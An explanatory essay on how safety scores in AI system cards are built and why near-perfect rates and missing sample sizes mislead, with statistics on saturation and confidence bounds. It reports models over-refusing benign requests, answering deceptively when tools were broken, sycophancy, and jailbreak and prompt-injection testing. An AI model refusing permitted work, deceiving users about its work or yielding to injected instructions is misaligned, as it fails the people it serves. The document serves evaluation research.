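# Near-perfect safety scores and missing sample sizes in AI system cards

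## What do the safety numbers in a system card measure?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests, capabilities and safeguards. Most of the safety results in a card are rates. The developer sends the model a batch of harmful requests and reports the share of answers that pass. In recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, many of these rates are between 99 and 100 percent. A rate that appears in a summary, a main table or a launch post becomes a headline figure, the number most readers will remember. It depends just as much on which prompts the developer chose and how the answers were marked as on the model, though readers will naturally take it as a fact about the model alone. Developers vary a lot in how much they disclose about the prompts and the marking.

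### From model cards to system cards

System cards began with the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record of who built it, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Researchers had found that commercial vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and what documentation existed gave buyers little warning. The cards were meant for a wide range of readers, including engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also asked developers to explain how they calculated each metric and, where possible, to give confidence intervals, meaning the range of true rates that fits the observed result. Their own sample card, for a program that detects smiles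 in photographs, included 95 percent intervals.

A model card covers one model, but the product people use usually adds filters, standing instructions and monitoring. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, 2022) proposed "System Cards" to describe how such components interact. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), included a pilot card for the ranking of Instagram feeds. Meta argued that the same kind of image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone gives an incomplete picture. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* tentatively identifies OpenAI's 2022 card for the image generator DALL-E 2 as the first for a generative model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed.

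Cards used to be one or two pages long, but the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* treats more than 200 pages as usual. The card it reviews, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two versions of a single model, opens with a four-page summary. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and outside firms contributed some. The company that writes the card therefore also does most of the testing, and it has a product to launch the same day.

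Regulators now read system cards too. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must publish a transparency report when they deploy such a model, and a system card can serve as that report. The biggest companies must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers therefore choose the metric and decide whether to report a sample size.

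### How a score comes about

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) is two years old and covers an early reasoning model, but one of its scores is unusually easy to retrace. The card reports that o1 scored 0.98 on a test drawn from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI took the test prompts from conversations that its moderation software had already scored for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. For each category, OpenAI picked the 200 conversations in which the user's last message scored highest. The card's appendix lists eleven categories, so the test has 2,200 items, though some conversations may appear in more than one category.

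A particular configuration of the model then answers them. The configuration includes whether the model has a system prompt (standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's message), separate filters, or extended reasoning. It can matter more than the choice of model. When Anthropic sent harmful requests to Claude Fable 5.1 through its bare programming interface, 94.67 percent of the answers were harmless, compared with 99.53 percent with the system prompt of the consumer site claude.ai. Developers can also get the configuration wrong. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the model's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days later because it had misconfigured the original run.

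Next, an autograder, which is a language model, compares each answer with a written policy and marks it as a pass or a fail. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative, and gives the example of a user who asked for an injection dose. The model declined to name the dose but gave specific detail on making an injection safer. The evaluation flagged many answers of this type for the procedural detail, even though they actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have given the same answers a higher score.

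Each pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of trials. On sexual content, o1 scored 0.945, which is 189 passes out of 200. Every WildChat category score in the appendix is a multiple of 0.005, as one answer to each of 200 conversations would produce. Adding up the eleven categories gives 47 failures in 2,200 trials, a pass rate of 0.979, which OpenAI rounded to 0.98 in the main table. For GPT-4o, the older model in the comparison, the same sum gives 120 failures and a pass rate of 0.945, matching the published score.

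### The metrics and their blind side

OpenAI calls the pass rate in that example not_unsafe. It is the share of answers that the grader does not judge to break OpenAI's content policy. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls it the safe completion rate and applies it to the model's actions as well as its text. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests where the answer did not help with the harm. Each company uses its own prompts, policies and graders, so a 99 from one cannot be ranked against a 97 from the other.

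When testers deliberately attack a model, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the harmful output or action. For example, the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones (questions with both legitimate and harmful purposes). Anthropic reports that the attacker extracted useful information for two of the 200 queries, both dual-use, which is an overall attack success rate of 1 percent.

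OpenAI prefers to report the defender success rate, which is 100 percent minus the attack success rate. On attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, OpenAI reports that this rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. The definition of a trial can also differ between metrics with the same name. In OpenAI's tests with attackers who adapt over a conversation, the model gets credit at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*, which is much harder than withstanding one.

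A program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would be useless, but it would do perfectly on all of these measures. It would score 100 percent on not_unsafe and on harmless response rate, and no attack on it would succeed. Developers therefore also test models on prompts that sound dangerous but are fine to answer, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model declines. OpenAI usually reports the share it doesn't decline, called not_overrefuse, where higher is better.

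On requests combining text and images, the o1 card lists GPT-4o at 0.99 for not_unsafe and 0.48 for not_overrefuse, so the model refused about half of the acceptable requests. The newer o1 scored 0.96 on both, but anyone looking only at the safety column would conclude that it was worse than GPT-4o. The *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a wider gap for GPT-4.5, which scored 0.99 on safety but answered only 31 percent of the harmless requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, could not tell even from both scores whether o1 had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or simply less cautious. He wanted to see its over-refusals at a setting where it also reached 0.99 on safety.

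Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show the trade-off within one model. Through the bare interface, the model refused none of the benign requests. On claude.ai, where the system prompt raised its harmless response rate by almost five points, it refused 0.34 percent of them. The increase in refusals is small compared with the gain in harmless responses, and readers can see this only because Anthropic reports both rates.

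### Reading the first table of the o1 card

The main table of disallowed-content results in OpenAI's o1 system card has five rows. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every row.

| Prompts | What the score counts | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, harmful | answers within policy (not_unsafe) | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Standard set, benign | requests answered (not_overrefuse) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
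| Harder set, harmful | answers within policy (not_unsafe) | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.92 |
| WildChat conversations | answers within policy (not_unsafe) | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.98 |
| XSTest, benign | requests answered (not_overrefuse) | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.948 | 0.94 |

In the top row, OpenAI's autograder judged that all four models nearly always stayed within policy on its standard harmful prompts. The models also answered at least nine in ten of the benign prompts, so blanket refusal doesn't explain the result. A model with little or no safety training would be unlikely to score this way. But the row is almost useless for comparing the four models, because their scores are all within 0.01 of each other.

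OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts are in the standard set, so a score of 0.995 could mean one failure in 200 or fifty in 10,000. A few months later, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) did give a count for one category. It has a similar table, broken down by category, in which many of the scores are 1. According to a footnote, o4-mini scored only 0.93 on extremist propaganda because it correctly refused 28 of just 30 prompts. The perfect scores have no such footnote, but o3's 1 in the same row presumably rests on the same 30 prompts.

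The scores also don't show how difficult the prompts were, although the third row strongly suggests that difficulty affects the result. GPT-4o's score on the same metric drops from 0.99 to 0.713 on prompts that OpenAI wrote to be harder. The gap is wider in the GPT-4.5 card, where the model scored 0.99 on the standard set and 0.51 on attacks that testers had developed against another OpenAI model, o3-mini.

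OpenAI also doesn't say how often the autograder is right. In the same card, it does report that a different grader, which looks for deception in o1's reasoning, was 92 percent accurate on a small internal test.

The table also doesn't show how much the scores vary, because it has no confidence intervals or results from repeated runs. The overall score of 1 for o1 is rounded up, since the appendix gives 0.98 for sexual content involving minors and 0.99 for sensitive personal data. Readers also have to guess how OpenAI combined the categories. A plain average of GPT-4o's twelve category scores is 0.98, but the main table gives 0.99, so OpenAI probably weighted the categories by their number of prompts, as it did for its image tests.

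The o1 column may not describe the model OpenAI released. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as Roon, who confirmed that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier version. Mowshowitz took this to cover the refusal tests as well, but nobody at OpenAI confirmed that. The card includes only a warning that production numbers "may vary slightly".

The GPT-4.5 card, from February 2025, repeats the o1 card's one-sentence description of how OpenAI built the WildChat test, giving its public source, its selection rule and its 200 conversations per category. That sentence lets an outsider work out how much one failure changes the score and question how the conversations were selected. Mowshowitz objected to the selection when he read the o1 card. He argued that the messages moderation software finds most blatant are the easiest real-world cases available. He may well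 be right, and he could make the argument only because OpenAI had published the rule.

OpenAI describes the standard set only as "our standard evaluation set for disallowed content and overrefusals". Under the same test name, GPT-4o's not_overrefuse score had fallen from 0.91 to 0.71 since December, and o1's from 0.93 to 0.79. New prompts, a stricter grader or updated models could explain the drop. Scores on XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts, also fell, so new prompts alone are unlikely to account for it. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was warning that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets all change.

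Three problems in this old table persist in the cards of 2026. Scores on the easier tests have saturated, meaning they have reached the ceiling and can no longer distinguish the best models. Cards often omit denominators, so a reader cannot work out how high a failure rate a perfect score still allows. And a developer can make a new model look safer than its data warrant, without printing anything false, by choosing which rows, baselines and axes to show.

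## Why do so many safety scores end up close to 100 percent?

In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 99.99 percent on tests of the instruction hierarchy, the rule that users can't override the standing instructions of the developer whose product they are using. OpenAI calls that result saturated and retires two older tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them as well. Scores on such tests are high partly because models have improved, but also because the prompts are often easy, developers train their models on the behaviour the tests check, and they run the same tests again with each new release.

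### Easy prompts, targeted training and repeated use

The older refusal tests are fixed lists of requests, and most of the requests appear to be blatantly harmful and so easy to recognise, such as a request for a threatening letter. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls refusal training a strong protection against openly malicious prompts but a brittle one when the user's intent is obscure. OpenAI's standard set also had few long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user is planning. A model could handle every blatant request correctly and still fail these tests. GPT-4o's much lower score on the harder prompts in the o1 card fits this explanation.

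Training pushes scores up more directly. OpenAI writes a content policy, trains the model to follow it, and then has an autograder check the model's answers against the same policy. If the training worked at all, the score should be high. Sometimes the training resembles the test even more closely. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them), OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a test of the same behaviour, the sycophancy score then fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on tasks with deliberately disabled tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. On a test with a broken browsing tool, GPT-5's reasoning model answered deceptively 11 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for o3. These results show how far a score can move when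 the training resembles the test, though they are not near-perfect.

The clearest case is prompt injection, where an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) discloses that both of its prompt-injection tests were "splits of the data we used for training". The test items came from the same pool as the training items, so OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how well the model resists new attacks. One of the tests covers connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports scores on this test for four successive models: 0.561, 0.992, 0.990 and 0.992. OpenAI doesn't say when it began training on this data, but the scores rose from 56 to 99 percent in one release and then barely moved, as one would expect if the training data was added between the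 first two models. The May card doesn't repeat the March warning, and OpenAI retired the test in September.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It cautions that a diagnosis requires evidence of the mechanism, beyond a suspicious pattern in the scores. OpenAI has supplied that evidence for the prompt-injection tests but not for the standard refusal set, and outsiders can't tell how closely the training prompts for that set resembled the test prompts.

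Scores on a test can also approach 100 percent without any of its items entering the training data. The developer sees which prompts the model fails, works on that weakness, compares several candidate versions and releases one that does well. After a few releases, there are few failures left to find. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of age on saturation in 60 public and private tests of language models. They classed 42.9 percent of the tests from the past two years as saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own. But when they modelled all the properties of the tests together, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and older and smaller tests were more saturated.

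Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference in their data, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so the comparison is weak. Secrecy matters little for safety tests anyway, because the developer usually owns the questions and can use them repeatedly.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest the benchmark allows. To measure saturation, they take the gap between the first and fifth highest model scores and divide it by its standard error, which estimates how much the gap would vary by chance on a test of that size. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or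 more as very high.

HealthBench tests how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and the GPT-6 Astra card gives scores for exactly five models, ranging from 55.8 to 58.3 out of 100. All five are OpenAI's own, so this example is only an illustration. The standard error depends on the size of the test, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. That turns 5,000 conversations into about 71, which gives a standard error of about 8.3 points. Dividing the 2.5-point gap between the highest and lowest scores by that standard error gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.91, which is very high. With the full 5,000 in the formula, the standard error falls to about 1 point and the index to 0.002, which is very low.

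So the same five scores can land at either end of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters across their whole collection. Using the full test size left the ranking of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 percent stayed in the same band, and most moved to a neighbouring one. Their best-known result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation (14 of them very high), therefore depends more on the choice of test size than the ranking does. Their collection covers knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar abilities, so it supports claims about refusal tests only by analogy.

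The HealthBench example also shows that a test can stop separating models well below 100. Akhtar and colleagues call a test stagnated, as opposed to saturated, if the best models are tied for some reason other than having reached the ceiling. A stagnated test can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives, as some mathematics tests did once models learned to reason at length. The index doesn't distinguish between the two conditions, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point where flaws in the test itself account for the remaining lost marks. If a later model scores 80, that belief was wrong and the test had only stagnated. Refusal tests are easier to classify because everyone agrees that the maximum is 100 percent, so a cluster of models at 99 has reached the ceiling, or nearly so.

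Models with tied scores may still give quite different answers. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions tried to use these differences to predict how well models would do on harder questions. They took questions that the three strongest models of one half-year had all answered correctly and treated them as a saturated test. They then collected correct answers to these questions from the next half-year's models, with the full record of how each model had worked, and used only these transcripts to predict the newer models' performance.

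The best method was to have a language model compare two transcripts at a time. Across 16 newer models, it cut the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. Neither scoring each transcript separately nor measuring simple features such as length significantly beat the baseline. Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning, and hiding it raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science.

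The method is not dependable yet. It underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which worked through problems in a way the older reference models had not. This makes it least reliable when a new type of model appears, which is when developers need it most. In mathematics and science, it also failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests on past periods.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* covers only capabilities, but the idea might carry over to safety. Two models may both refuse a request, one immediately and the other after reasoning most of the way to a harmful answer. Both pass, and a reader can't see the difference from the pass rate alone.

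### How OpenAI replaced its tests

OpenAI has usually responded to saturation by writing a harder test. The o1 card of December 2024 already included one, the "challenging" set, which separated four models that had nearly tied on the standard prompts.

By August 2025, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the standard set "relatively saturated" and wrote that it "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". It planned to stop publishing the set soon. The replacement was the Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations modelled on real use, in several languages and with many turns. OpenAI had introduced these benchmarks with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI doesn't list the challenging set from the o1 card among its tests of disallowed content for GPT-5, or explain what became of it.

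On the new benchmarks, OpenAI found that GPT-5's faster model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, and significantly better on requests for help with crimes. Its staff read the sexual content and judged the violations to be low severity. On the standard set, however, the differences OpenAI discusses between GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 were all within the noise.

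Scores on tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, also ended up close to 100 percent. The GPT-5 card used a method called StrongReject, which wraps a known jailbreak around a harmful request. GPT-5's reasoning model scored between 0.995 and 0.999 in all four categories. By March 2026 OpenAI had replaced StrongReject with simulated attackers that probe the model and change their approach over a conversation.

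OpenAI now tests for prompt injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose first results appeared in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, scored 99.99 percent on the GPT-Red tests of the instruction hierarchy, so those tests went from new to saturated within about one generation. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to generate attacks for training, which is probably a large part of the reason.

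The Production Benchmarks have stayed in use longer. They were still OpenAI's main test of harmful requests for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the later GPT-6.1 Terra and has a section under the same heading, "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts". The scores in the OpenAI card for GPT-5.5 Instant show why the benchmarks were worth keeping. They are not_unsafe rates in percent, so higher is better. The newest model comes first, and rows are ordered from its largest gain over GPT-5.3 Instant to its largest drop. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change between those two models.

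| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 95.7 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 90.7 |
| Violent crime | 93.4 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 92.1 |
| Self-harm | 87.8 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 83.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 81.0 | 84.5 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| Other sexual content | 80.6* | 85.7 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 100 | 98.1 | 100 |
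| Hate | 82.7 | 90.4 | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| Gore | 70.3* | 86.7 | 76.6 | 84.4 |

The newest model did worse than its predecessor in six of the eight categories, but only two of the drops are statistically significant. Even the fall on hate from 90.4 to 82.7 percent is not significant, which suggests that the sets are small. The extremism scores would fit a set of 53 prompts, since 52 out of 53 is 98.1 percent and 50 out of 53 is 94.3 percent. Still, the scores have room to rise as well as fall, and a reader can see where the model may have got worse.

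The same card has a test with combined text and images on which every earlier model scored at least 0.98. GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in all four categories, with the score for erotic content dropping from 1.000 to 0.990. OpenAI writes that these regressions have low statistical significance, which is reasonable for each one taken alone. However, the text benchmark also showed a significant drop in the score for sexual content, so the small drop in the erotic content score may well have been real.

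### Tests built from earlier models' failures

A harder test can also make a comparison between an old model and a new one unfair. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around conversations where its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses", according to its March 2026 card. The older models start at a disadvantage because OpenAI chose prompts they had failed on.

Suppose two equally safe models each score 98 percent on the same 10,000 prompts. Each model fails on 200 prompts, which stay the same when it is retested, and one model's failures are independent of the other's. The developer then turns the older model's 200 failures into a new, challenging test. The older model scores 0 percent. The newer one fails on about 2 percent of these prompts, as it would on any others, so it gets about 196 right and scores about 98 percent, even though it is no safer than the older model.

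If the developer had built the test from the newer model's failures, the result would be reversed. A test built from both models' failures would have about 396 prompts, and each model would pass about half of them.

A significance test doesn't help here, because it doesn't account for how the prompts were chosen. For the comparison in the table above, OpenAI used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two models got different marks. In the example there are about 196 such prompts on the challenging test, and the newer model does better on every one. The difference would be overwhelmingly significant, but that would only rule out luck in the answers.

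This example is extreme, and the distortion will usually be smaller in practice. A model doesn't always fail on the same prompts when the developer runs it again. If every failure were a fluke, the older model would pass about 98 percent of the prompts it had failed when retested, and the distortion would disappear. Models from the same company probably also share weaknesses, because they share much of their training. If the newer model failed on half of the older model's 200 failures, it would score 50 percent to the older model's 0, even though it is no safer.

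OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra much like the example. It instructed attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models. It reports lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than for Astra and says "This is expected". It also warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic" in the Production Benchmarks. Both warnings are in the body of the card, near the scores. In the summary at the top, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" without mentioning how it made the prompts.

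As a precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts in this set from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. This helps to show that Astra hasn't just learned one attacker's habits. It doesn't remove Astra's head start, because the attackers were told to break past models, not Astra.

OpenAI's other jailbreak test provides better evidence that the improvement is real. Its simulated attackers adapt to the model's replies, so each model faces attacks aimed at it rather than prompts chosen because they beat an older model. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on its predecessors in this test too. Some of the gap on the fixed prompts must therefore be real, though we can't tell from the two tests how much.

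The table for GPT-5.5 Instant is also less open to this objection than it might seem. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks before it released any of the four models in the table, so none of them had its own mistakes built into the test unless OpenAI has since added newer failures. The newest model's lower scores in most categories also don't suggest that the test favored it.

Similar selection affects tests that don't measure refusals. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's answer as wrong. One of its two measures for GPT-6 Astra is whether the model repeats the error that the user flagged in the earlier model's answer. For its test of gender stereotypes, OpenAI picked more than 600 prompts that had drawn highly biased answers from GPT-4o-mini. It considers them about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the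 result by ten before publishing it. This rough correction assumes that the prompts are ten times harder than usual for every model. They may not be for a newer model, if its biases show up on other prompts.

Testing on ordinary conversations can also produce near-perfect scores. In March 2026, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, with identifying details removed, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer for each. An automated system then labelled the answers. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. The score is this high because hardly any ordinary conversations come close to harassment. It is difficult to build one prompt set of manageable size that both represents normal use and separates good models from each other.

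### What a saturated test is still good for

OpenAI uses its estimates from ordinary conversations mainly to check that a new model hasn't become much worse. Saturated tests can do this too, because a model whose safety training has gone badly wrong will not score 99 percent. But they can't show which of two good models is safer.

A recent example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested before launch. One benchmark in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) consists of requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on orders for genetic material. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused these requests even with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, also without the classifiers, rarely refused. SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI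 its first findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request, and released the model on November 17.

The final score was perfect, and readers tend to skim past perfect scores in a system card. Without the test, OpenAI might have released a model that relied entirely on its outer filters for this type of request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused every time, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the problem.

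OpenAI also found a regression in GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks fall. He approves of the plain reporting but doesn't find steady scores reassuring. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment results were similar to those of GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows, so he takes similar scores to mean "we are losing ground". His worry applies to regression tests in general, because they check whether a new model still meets the old standard, and a more capable model may need to meet a higher one.

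A saturated score is sometimes good news. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself. They argue that if a test is valid and covers the task well, several models scoring near the maximum may have mastered that task. This is probably true of blatant requests for harmful content, which the leading models now refuse almost every time.

When a developer stops publishing a test's results because every model passes, readers lose a way to spot a model that does worse. OpenAI can keep running its standard set privately and will notice if a new model suddenly scores 0.90, but readers of its system cards won't. The harder sets are a poor substitute because their scores can't be compared from one card to the next.

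## How much can a score of 100 percent hide when the number of trials is missing?

The perfect score of OpenAI's o3 on extremist propaganda presumably rests on just 30 prompts. A model that failed on 5 percent of such prompts would answer all 30 without a mistake about one time in five, but would have practically no chance of doing so on 3,000. A developer could report "100%" in both cases, and readers would need the number of prompts to distinguish them. When a card omits that number, readers can sometimes work it out from other numbers in the card.

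### The zero-failure bound

Treat each trial as a pass or a fail, and suppose that the model fails each one independently with the same unknown probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

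p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This bound is the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Trials, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
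| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With no failures on o3's 30 prompts, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5 percent. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded on none of its 100 harmful queries to Claude Fable 5.1, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 3 percent on queries of that kind. To show at the same confidence level that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

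The bound is a worst case, and the true failure rate may be much lower. A model that passes 50 trials out of 50 may well fail only once in a thousand, but 50 trials are too few to show it. A lower score can be stronger evidence of safety than a perfect one if it comes from many more trials. Suppose one model passes 50 out of 50 and another passes 9,950 out of 10,000. The second scores 99.5 percent, but the same method rules out any failure rate above about 0.6 percent for it, compared with 5.8 percent for the first.

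All of this applies only to trials like those in the test. In a September 2026 revision of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings. More trials of the same kind wouldn't establish that either.

### Why the usual error margin vanishes at 100 percent

Developers who report uncertainty often print a margin after the score, as in "96.34% (± 0.16%)". The standard formula for a 95 percent margin is

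m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is now the observed pass rate. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. It also uses the observed rate as a stand-in for the true one. At 100 percent, 1 − p is zero, so the margin is zero too, whether the model passed three trials or three million.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports an over-refusal rate of "0.00% (± 0.00%)" with extended thinking, which taken literally means no uncertainty. With standard thinking, the rate was 0.05 percent (± 0.08). If Anthropic used the standard formula, that margin corresponds to roughly 3,000 answers. With no refusals in 3,000 answers, the true rate could still be 0.1 percent, so the zero may not reflect any real difference between the two settings. The range for standard thinking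 also extends down to minus 0.03 percent, though a rate can't be negative.

By 2026, Anthropic had stopped printing the zero margins, and the Claude Fable 5.1 card gives no margin for scores of 100 or 0 percent. This avoids a misleading number, but for the scores that look most impressive, it also removes the reader's only clue to the size of the test.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the standard formula for confidence intervals is unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true pass rates at random and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four test sizes, from 3 items to 100. They then counted how often the interval contained the true rate, which a 95 percent interval should do 95 percent of the time. The standard formula's intervals did so 92.5 percent of the time at 100 items and less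 often at smaller sizes.

That shortfall understates the problem for safety scores, because the simulation spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Safety scores cluster near 100 percent, where the formula is least accurate. A model that fails 1 percent of the time will pass every item in 37 percent of 100-item tests, and each time the formula will produce a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that draws repeated samples from the observed results, has the same defect, because every sample drawn from a perfect score is also perfect.

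Even a few thousand items don't fully solve the problem near 100 percent, because the formula's reliability there depends on the number of failures. With one, two or three failures on a test of ordinary size, its range extends past 100 percent. Both ranges end above 100 percent in Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 on single-turn child safety requests (one message and one answer), which give a harmless response rate of 99.90 percent (± 0.15) through the bare interface and 99.98 percent (± 0.05) on claude.ai.

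Bowyer and colleagues compare three methods that avoid these problems:

- A Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error worked out from the candidate true rate instead of the observed rate. After n passes and no failures, it allows failure rates up to 3.84/(n + 3.84).
- An exact interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, comes directly from the probabilities of each possible number of passes, without the bell curve. After a clean run it allows failure rates up to 1 − 0.025^(1/n).
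- A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible before the test, here that all rates from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely. The results then update that assumption, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of what remains.

The table applies each method to a test of 50 items, with ranges for the true pass rate in percent.

| Method | 50 of 50 passed | 49 of 50 passed |
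|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 100 to 100 | 94.1 to 101.9 |
| Wilson | 92.9 to 100 | 89.5 to 99.6 |
| Exact | 92.9 to 100 | 89.4 to 99.95 |
| Bayesian | 93.0 to 99.95 | 89.6 to 99.5 |

After 50 clean trials, these intervals allow a failure rate of up to about 7 percent, while the zero-failure bound allows up to 5.8 percent. The intervals' limit is higher because they split the 5 percent risk of error between two ends, while the bound puts all of it at one end.

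Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. For a perfect score, all three give nearly the same answer. Each takes a line or two of code to compute but requires the number of trials.

### What rounding hides and what it gives away

A perfect score may also be rounded up, as o1's overall score of 1 was. If a developer rounds to whole percentages, a model with four failures in 1,000 trials scores 99.6 percent and appears in the table as 100. With four failures, the test can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 0.9 percent, three times the figure for a run with no failures. This can't happen on a test of 50 items, because a single failure lowers the score to 98. Rounding is therefore most misleading on large tests, which would otherwise support the strongest claims.

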